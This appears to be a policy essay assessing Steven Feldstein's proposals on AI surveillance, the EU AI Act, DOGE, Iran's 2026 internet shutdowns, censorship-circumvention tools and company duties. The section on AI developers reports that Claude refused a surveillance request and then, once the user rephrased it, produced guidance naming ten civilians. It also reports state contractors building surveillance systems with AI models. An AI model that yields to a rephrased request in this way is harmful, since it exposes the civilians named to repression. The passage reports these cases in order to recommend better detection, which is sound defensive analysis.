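- Governments should replace general statements on AI ethics with concrete rules based on human rights law, including limits on their use of personal data bought from commercial brokers.
- Agencies that use AI surveillance should publish regular risk assessments. They should also assess the human rights impact of particular uses in advance, such as flying drones over a protest.
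- Civil society groups and outside researchers should help write the rules from the start, instead of commenting at the end. Citizens don't need to understand the code, but they should be able to judge what a system does to them.
- National task forces or similar bodies should keep reviewing the effects of surveillance.
- A permanent international body of governments, companies and civil society should develop norms, sponsor research and bring activists together with engineers while products are still at the design stage.
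- Democracies should form coalitions to promote shared digital values.

The requirement to assess a system in advance would have helped in Belgrade only if someone had the power to stop the purchase when the assessment fell short. A task force that can only advise is also weaker than the courts in Feldstein's 2019 test.

Feldstein wanted the international body to admit only governments and companies with strong records, and named Egypt, Pakistan, NSO Group and the facial recognition company Clearview AI as examples of those to exclude. He had good reason, since autocracies regularly win seats on the UN Human Rights Council. But in 2020 he had objected to a small club of democracies partly because it left out the swing states, and a strict entry requirement would exclude many of them again. Excluding Clearview might also embarrass the founders, because American law enforcement agencies use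 its software.

### Regulate, suspend or ban?

Feldstein favours regulated use of facial recognition and other AI surveillance. In his 2022 essay, he mentions Portland, Oregon's complete ban on facial recognition and the UN human rights office's call for a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, but he endorses neither. He is stricter about emotion recognition, which supposedly reads feelings from faces, and software that identifies ethnicity. He wants his proposed body to "preempt" both, which is close to asking for a ban.

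Supporters of regulated use can point to London. *Prolaznici pod budnim okom kamera* (Ilić, 2026) reported that live facial recognition there had led to 2,500 arrests, a real benefit that a ban would give up. But the number does not show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway, or how many faces they scanned to find them. According to *Londonska policija oduševljena* (Kojcic, 2026), no law regulates the technology. If so, London fails the same first question as Belgrade, despite Britain's much stronger institutions.

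Opponents argue that scanning everyone in a public place can never be proportionate, however good the safeguards. SHARE Foundation's *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance* takes this view and calls the practice unconstitutional. Andrej Petrovski, the group's director of technology, told RFE/RL that Serbia has a history of abuse of power without accountability, and that abuse of the system cannot be prevented. A ban is also easier to enforce than safeguards, because an observer can tell whether police are using facial recognition at all more easily than whether each search was necessary.

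A moratorium is a compromise that leaves open the possibility of lawful use but requires the government to write the rules before it uses the equipment. Serbia's government used the equipment first.

The case for a ban or moratorium is strongest where courts and regulators are weak. This follows from Feldstein's view that the quality of governance determines whether a government abuses its tools. Regulated use makes sense where judges actually refuse requests, but in a country like Serbia it mostly gives the police a legal basis for using the technology. Having no law has worked there as an informal moratorium, and has probably protected people better than either draft law would have.

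### The EU's AI Act

Feldstein has treated European regulation mainly as a counterweight to China. In 2022 he warned that Beijing was writing AI rules quickly and that its influence could weaken the role of human rights in global standards. He named the EU's draft AI Act and parallel work at the Council of Europe as ways for democracies to respond. In *Evaluating Europe’s Push to Enact AI Regulations*, published in *Democratization*, Feldstein (2023) described Europe's norm-building as an effort to get EU priorities into AI governance.

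He also made a prediction about the content. Some groups wanted the EU to prohibit biometric surveillance altogether, but he thought requirements for court authorisation or limits on keeping data were more likely. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, combines bans with exceptions:

| Use | Main rule | Main exceptions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Ban | Searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; imminent threats to life; terrorist threats; suspects in listed serious crimes |
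| Facial recognition on recorded footage | Legal, as a "high-risk" use | Police searching for a suspect must request authorisation within 48 hours, but not for the first identification of a possible suspect |
| Using biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation | Ban | Labelling or filtering of lawfully obtained data, including by police |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in workplaces and schools | Medical and safety uses; police and border agencies may still use it |
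| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build a recognition database | Ban | Does not cover databases built in other ways, such as from driving licences |

The rules for live recognition closely resemble Feldstein's 2019 test. A member state must first pass a law that allows it. Each use must be strictly necessary for one of the listed aims, and a court or independent authority must approve it in advance. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

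The Act is weaker in other areas. It does not apply to national security, the justification governments most often give for intrusive surveillance. Feldstein had criticised iBorderCtrl, an EU-backed trial of automated lie detection on migrants in Greece, Hungary and Latvia, and psychologists doubted that anyone could reliably read a state of mind from a face. The Act classifies such systems at borders as high-risk but does not ban them, which is less than he wanted on emotion recognition.

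The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules, including those on recorded footage, were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

It is uncertain whether other countries will copy the Act. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to shape rules worldwide through the size of its market. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this influence faces new challenges and opportunities. Serbia offers some evidence that it still works, since the commissioner and the campaigners there drew their best arguments from a data protection law modelled on the EU's.

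But Serbia is also a candidate for EU membership, and the AI Act could weaken the campaigners' position. According to the report that Biometric Update covered, the EU rules do not prohibit remote biometric identification in public spaces. A third Serbian draft law could copy the Act's exceptions and present them as European standards. Serbia would then have the legal basis it lacked in 2019, but little of the protection unless judges were willing to say no.

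### The United States

In January 2019 Feldstein worried about surveillance in advanced democracies but thought the risk there was "less acute" because these countries had strong checks and balances and their citizens had defeated abuses before. He saw much greater danger in backsliding countries such as Poland, Hungary and the Philippines.

In September 2026, Feldstein and Joshi named the United States, Argentina and Italy among the countries whose historically low repression scores had risen. They wrote that elected leaders who had turned against democratic norms were adopting tactics that "corrode privacy".

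The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the subject of a 2025 essay by Feldstein and McKenzie Carrier, shows how the risk has changed. President Trump created DOGE on his first day back in office in January 2025 and put the businessman Elon Musk in charge. Larkin (2025) explained in *100 Days of DOGE* that DOGE gained unprecedented access to federal data. CNN reported that DOGE was combining tax, social security and health records into a database for immigration enforcement. According to Reuters, officials told some government employees that DOGE was using AI to search at least one agency's communications for hostility to Trump.

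The administration's justification was efficiency. The stated purpose of its order creating DOGE was to modernise federal technology and raise productivity. A later order, with the stated aim of stopping waste, fraud and abuse, directed agencies to remove "information silos" that kept their data apart. This argument has some merit, because an agency that can't see another's records may keep paying someone who has died or claimed twice. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) notes that earlier governments also tried to combine federal data on a large scale. The administration also disputed some of the reports. The Environmental Protection Agency said it was looking at AI to improve its work but denied using it for personnel decisions with DOGE.

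Feldstein's three questions help distinguish these programmes. Stopping fraud and enforcing immigration law are legitimate aims, but the legal basis for sharing the data is in dispute. Several lawsuits allege that DOGE's access violated the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how agencies share personal information. Proportionality is also doubtful, because a database that joins the tax and health records of millions of people exposes far more people than any investigation needs. Searching employees' messages for disloyalty to the president, if it happened, would lack a legitimate aim because it would serve only the people in power.

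*Difficulties Documenting DOGE* (2026) reports that DOGE's dissolution was announced in November 2025. Closing the unit does not by itself separate any records that agencies have already combined.

In 2026 Feldstein listed the United States among the countries where repression is growing. This does not strictly contradict what he wrote in 2019, because a country's score can rise and still be low, and "less acute" was a comparison with fragile democracies. But he had expected checks and balances to contain the danger. DOGE's data projects probably explain little of the American increase, since none of the eight questions behind his repression index covers merged government databases. Hungary, one of his three warning cases in 2019, has since voted out its entrenched leader.

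Feldstein's account of what erodes democratic safeguards has also changed. In 2019 he asked whether the temptation to use AI would gradually weaken them. In his 2026 account, leaders turn against the safeguards first and then adopt the technology. This is a problem for his 2022 recommendations because most of them depend on the government to write the rules, publish the assessments and invite its critics to take part.

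## Support for activists and demands on technology companies

Steven Feldstein's *The Rise of Digital Repression* ends with advice for opposition movements and for activists under autocrats, who can't wait for their governments to write better surveillance rules. His central idea is that civil society can increase the consequences governments face for repression.

The strategy relies on what researchers call the dictator's digital dilemma. Rulers want to control the internet, but businesses need it fairly open. Thai authorities planned to send all traffic through a single state-run gateway, then reconsidered after a public outcry about the effect on investors.

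Feldstein set out the methods in detail a year later, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Government Internet Shutdowns Are Changing* (2022). Activists can publicise the economic damage of a shutdown so that companies join them in opposing it. One estimate put the cost of fifty shutdowns in 2021 at $5.45 billion. Activists can also go to court. In Sudan, a judge first ordered the telecom company Zain to reconnect only the person who had sued it, but a class action later restored access across the country. Activists can also collect evidence with apps that attach technical data to a video, so that investigators can verify it months later.

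Activists can also get around the restrictions, so that the government gains less from them. When Ethiopia cut off the internet in the Oromia region during protests in 2015 and 2016, it left the capital connected. Jawar Mohammed, a leader of the protests, told Feldstein that each district paid for someone to travel to the capital. News from the districts came by text message or on paper, and Jawar put it online. To stop this, the government would have had to cut off the capital too, at a much higher cost to the economy.

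These proposals depend on the ruler caring about the economic cost of repression. Feldstein acknowledged that Turkmenistan's leaders, who block most foreign platforms, prefer isolation to growth.

Academic reviewers have mostly praised other parts of the book. In the passages Carnegie quotes, the political scientist Anita Gohdes called it "the most detailed stocktaking" of digital repression to date, and Reyhan Topal singled out its indexes. Both comments concern Feldstein's evidence on repression, not whether his strategy for resisting it works.

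### What to do about internet shutdowns

In January 2019, Feldstein said activists needed money, training, technical help and encryption. By 2022, he was naming specific programs and explaining when to install them.

Access Now had counted 196 internet shutdowns in 2018, 213 in 2019 and 155 in 2020. Feldstein's 2022 paper predicted that complete blackouts would become less common because they do so much economic damage. He expected governments to block particular sites and apps instead, and to turn temporary cuts into permanent controls. The type of shutdown matters a lot to activists, because no tool works against all of them:

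| Tool | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual private network (VPN), such as Psiphon | Sends traffic through a server abroad | Useless without a connection; governments can block it; some VPNs sell users' data |
| Private server, such as Outline | Someone sets up a server abroad and shares access with people they know | Needs a connection and a host with some technical skill |
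| Serverless tool, such as Geneva | Breaks up data so that the censor's filter doesn't recognise it | Can't get past a block on a site's numerical address |
| Mesh network, such as Bridgefy or Briar | Phones pass messages to each other by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, about 100 metres at a time | No access to websites; needs many users close together |

Some of these tools carry risks. University of London researchers found that moderately skilled hackers could identify Bridgefy's users, read their messages and shut down the network. Outline comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit whose engineers commented on drafts of Feldstein's paper, though he did mention Outline's drawbacks.

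Feldstein's main advice to citizens was to install several tools before an election, a planned protest or another likely trigger, because it is often too late to download anything once a shutdown starts. The tools should also be free and simple, because people will use "whatever is working, easiest, and freest", as an analyst at Psiphon put it. Local groups should spread them. During Iran's 2019 shutdown, experienced Psiphon users put up flyers in apartment buildings telling neighbours where they could learn how to get a copy. Feldstein also recommended methods that need little technology, such as the foreign SIM cards and motorbike messengers that Sudanese protesters used.

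Feldstein wanted democracies to provide emergency money for digital rights groups, subsidise the tools and pay for lawsuits. He also wanted them to restrict exports of filtering equipment and use targeted sanctions instead of broad ones. Sanctions on Iran had stopped people there from using tools hosted on services such as Google Cloud and given the authorities an excuse to build a separate national network.

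Some American politicians wanted to restore internet access from outside, with satellites or balloons. Feldstein thought this was rarely practical. Police can spot satellite dishes, governments can jam the signal, and a company is supposed to get a country's permission before broadcasting into it.

### Iran in 2026

Three internet shutdowns in Iran have since severely tested this advice. The government cut off the internet for about half of the twelve-day war in June 2025, and again on 8 January 2026, during mass protests. It eased the second shutdown slightly on 28 January, according to War on the Rocks, a national security publication. The third began on 28 February, after American and Israeli air strikes. Filter.Watch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) records that traffic on the three main networks had fallen to nearly zero by about 3:30 that afternoon. The shutdown lasted 88 days,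 until 26 May, and O'Neil (2026), of the American Foreign Policy Council, calls it the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history.

Feldstein's prediction that complete blackouts would decline did not hold in Iran. He was more accurate about selective access. Filter.Watch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes a two-tier system in January, with a "whitelist" of approved access. Alimardani's *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool* (2026) explains that during the war, the regime offered people a connection if they spread its message.

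Feldstein's first piece of advice, to prepare, was feasible. The protests began in late December, so Iranians had more than a week to install tools before the January shutdown. They had only hours before the February shutdown, but by then they had been through two others within a year.

VPNs helped far fewer people than they would have during ordinary blocking. Millions of volunteers abroad donated bandwidth, according to War on the Rocks, but this can only have helped Iranians who still had some connection to the outside world. The Washington Examiner's *Iran's internet is back, until it isn't* linked the black market in VPNs to the regime, so some users may have been paying the people who had cut them off. Mesh networks could at best have carried messages around a neighbourhood or a crowd, and could not have sent a video abroad.

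Satellite internet did better than Feldstein expected. Some Iranians got online in January through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, and Uren (2026), in *You Can't Block Space Internet*, wrote that this "didn't happen by chance". But the government made owning a Starlink terminal a crime and used military-grade jammers, two of the obstacles Feldstein had warned about. Tech Policy Press' *What Iran's Internet Shutdown Reveals About Starlink* similarly argues that satellite internet is not beyond a state's control. Feldstein was right that it would not reconnect a whole country, but it was one of the only ways to get information out for the few people who had a terminal and would risk using it. O'Neil sees promise in satellites that connect directly to ordinary mobile phones, without a dish, but thinks the technology still has major limitations.

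Economic cost did not stop the Iranian government either. The Washington Examiner put the cost of the blackout at about $37 million a day, or $3.3 billion in all. A government at war and afraid of losing power will accept losses that would worry Thailand's government. Iran's government could also reduce the damage by selling access to some users. The measures that worked therefore helped mainly people with equipment, money or official approval, while most Iranians stayed offline.

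In June an Iranian communications official said that the era of internet shutdowns was over and that the country could now manage "severe crises" without them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iranian communications official says internet blackouts are over*. This might be good news, but it could also mean that the authorities expect more targeted controls to be enough.

### What companies should do

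Feldstein asks different things of platforms and of surveillance vendors, and has said much less about AI developers.

Platforms such as Facebook can do harm without selling anything to a government. In a 2021 USIP interview, *Digital Technology's Evolving Role in Politics, Protest and Repression*, Feldstein asked whether Facebook or Chinese surveillance firms had done more to help President Duterte's repression in the Philippines. Duterte relied mostly on disinformation and harassment, and Facebook was the main channel for both.

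In 2022 Feldstein asked platforms to protect users' data better in authoritarian countries and to consult the public before changing their rules on privacy or content there. He said Google and Apple should allow only secure VPNs in their app stores. He also said telecom companies should interpret shutdown orders as narrowly as the law allows and publish them in a standard format, so that governments have to explain themselves.

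A company that refuses a government order puts its staff and its business at risk. Russia threatened to prosecute local employees of Google and Apple unless the companies removed an app made by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Leaving the country may not help either. When the Norwegian company Telenor decided to leave Myanmar after the 2021 coup, it arranged to sell its network to a group with a notoriously poor human rights record. Feldstein thought large firms would usually give in quietly unless they were also under pressure to resist. He wanted companies to work together in resisting, and democracies to support those that did. Lawsuits like the one against Zain also help, because they make it expensive for companies to obey, but they only work where courts will rule against the government.

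Surveillance and censorship vendors have less reason to resist, because repressive governments are their customers. In the USIP interview, Feldstein named Sandvine, which had supplied censorship technology to Algeria and Uzbekistan, and Oracle, which had sold surveillance equipment in China. He wanted the vendors' home governments to limit exports of deep packet inspection equipment, which examines the contents of internet traffic. New Zealand uses the same technology to block child abuse material, so a complete ban would be hard to justify, and officials would again have to judge each buyer.

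Feldstein has offered AI developers little beyond his 2019 call for engineers and policymakers to work together. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) offers them much more. The paper, by three researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on activists, examines governments' use of AI against dissidents and exiles abroad.

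The researchers' evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which reports that spyware vendors, state contractors and others used the company's Claude models to build and run surveillance. One system reviewed at least 15 to 30 foreign media articles a day. Anoni.net's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises the cases and what the researchers asked for.

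They want AI companies to disclose this kind of misuse. Anthropic has done so, but without a common format nobody can tell whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI has the same problem. The proposal closely resembles Feldstein's call for standard reports from telecom companies.

The researchers also want companies to notify the targets, as Google and Apple already do when a state attacks one of their users. This is harder for an AI company, because the person under surveillance may never have used its product. They suggest warning whole communities instead, in languages those communities understand.

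Companies should also get better at detecting and refusing repressive requests. Claude refused several, including some for covert interrogation. But in one domestic case it refused to write a surveillance report, then produced guidance that named ten civilians after the user rephrased the request. The researchers recommend looking for suspicious combinations, such as social media monitoring with geolocation and guesses about someone's politics. That seems better than searching for keywords, although investigators who document war crimes also combine social media posts with geolocation, so a crude filter would stop them too.

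Finally, companies should keep detailed records for lawsuits and criminal investigations. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese version of the same summary, adds that which records to keep depends on local law and is still disputed. Such records could endanger people if a hostile government obtained them.

The researchers base these demands on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Feldstein also favours, but the principles are not binding. As of 8 November, Anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI. AI companies can cut off a customer who uses their servers, which a spyware exporter often cannot do. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, but in one the finished surveillance system ran on a model on the operator's own computers, so Anthropic could not turn it off.

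### The loss of American funding

Much of Feldstein's 2022 advice to democracies involved spending more money, but the United States has instead cut spending. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, Feldstein's former employer. In *Steve Feldstein on Bytes, Bullets, Blood and Borders*, Hendrix (2026) linked this to the end of "so many of the United States' investments in internet freedom".

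The Trump administration cut foreign aid for reasons that had little to do with the internet. Trump's January 2025 order pausing aid described the aid bureaucracy as out of line with American interests. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83 percent of USAID's programmes, arguing that the spending had not served the national interest and had sometimes harmed it.

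Feldstein saw a wider retreat from cooperation. "Digital solidarity is out. Tech sovereignty is in," he wrote in May 2025 in the introduction to a Carnegie Endowment essay collection. If governments mainly want control of their own technology, they have less reason to pay for VPNs for people in other countries. This funding matters because, as his 2022 paper shows, free tools still need servers and programmers, and people on low incomes often can't afford a subscription. American support has not stopped entirely, since the US response to Iran's shutdowns in 2026 included help with getting around them.

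### Does technology help protesters win?

In September 2026 Feldstein and Joshi argued that the technologies used for repression also help people resist it. They cited Hungary, where exposing corruption and opening channels outside the state-controlled media contributed to the defeat of a powerful incumbent, and Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts forced their leaders from office.

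Ogden and Hagen (2023), in *Digital Repression*, describe how hopes for "liberation technology" grew after social media helped protesters organise against the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya during the Arab uprisings of 2011. Governments then learned to use the same tools. Feldstein expected this "cat-and-mouse struggle" to continue.

The three cases show that technology was useful, but not that it decided the outcome. Hungarian voters may have had other reasons to want a change, and voters can remove a corrupt government only if the votes are counted fairly. Bangladesh cut off the internet in July 2024 and Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025, yet both countries' leaders soon fell. Perhaps the restrictions made people angrier. Feldstein's 2022 paper cites research that Egypt's 2011 shutdown was followed by larger protests and that shutdowns in India were associated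 with more violence. Or perhaps the protesters did not depend much on the internet by then.

It is also easy to pick cases in which the protesters won. Iranians had smartphones and social media too, and their government survived the January protests. In 2021, Feldstein said that digital repression had less effect in countries such as Bangladesh, which lacked disciplined security forces, than in China or Russia. If so, the strength of the state may explain more of the outcome than the protesters' technology does. "Contributed to" is a fair description of Hungary, but "forced" overstates the role of smartphones if it means that the protests would have failed without them.

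There is even less evidence that AI itself helps activists. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Gladstein, 2026) describes how the Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents, began teaching them to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The turning point was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with many AI models and became popular in January 2026. Gladstein writes that dissidents could now do in hours, for ten or a hundred dollars, what used to take weeks or months and cost thousands.

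That is plausible for tasks such as building a website or writing a financial report, which AI agents do well. But his organisation builds and promotes these agents, and lower costs don't guarantee that a campaign will succeed. An agent that handles an activist's messages and contacts also holds the information the police want. Gladstein therefore looks forward to activists running models on their own devices, where no company can watch or censor them. For the same reason, no company could stop a government from using such a model for surveillance.
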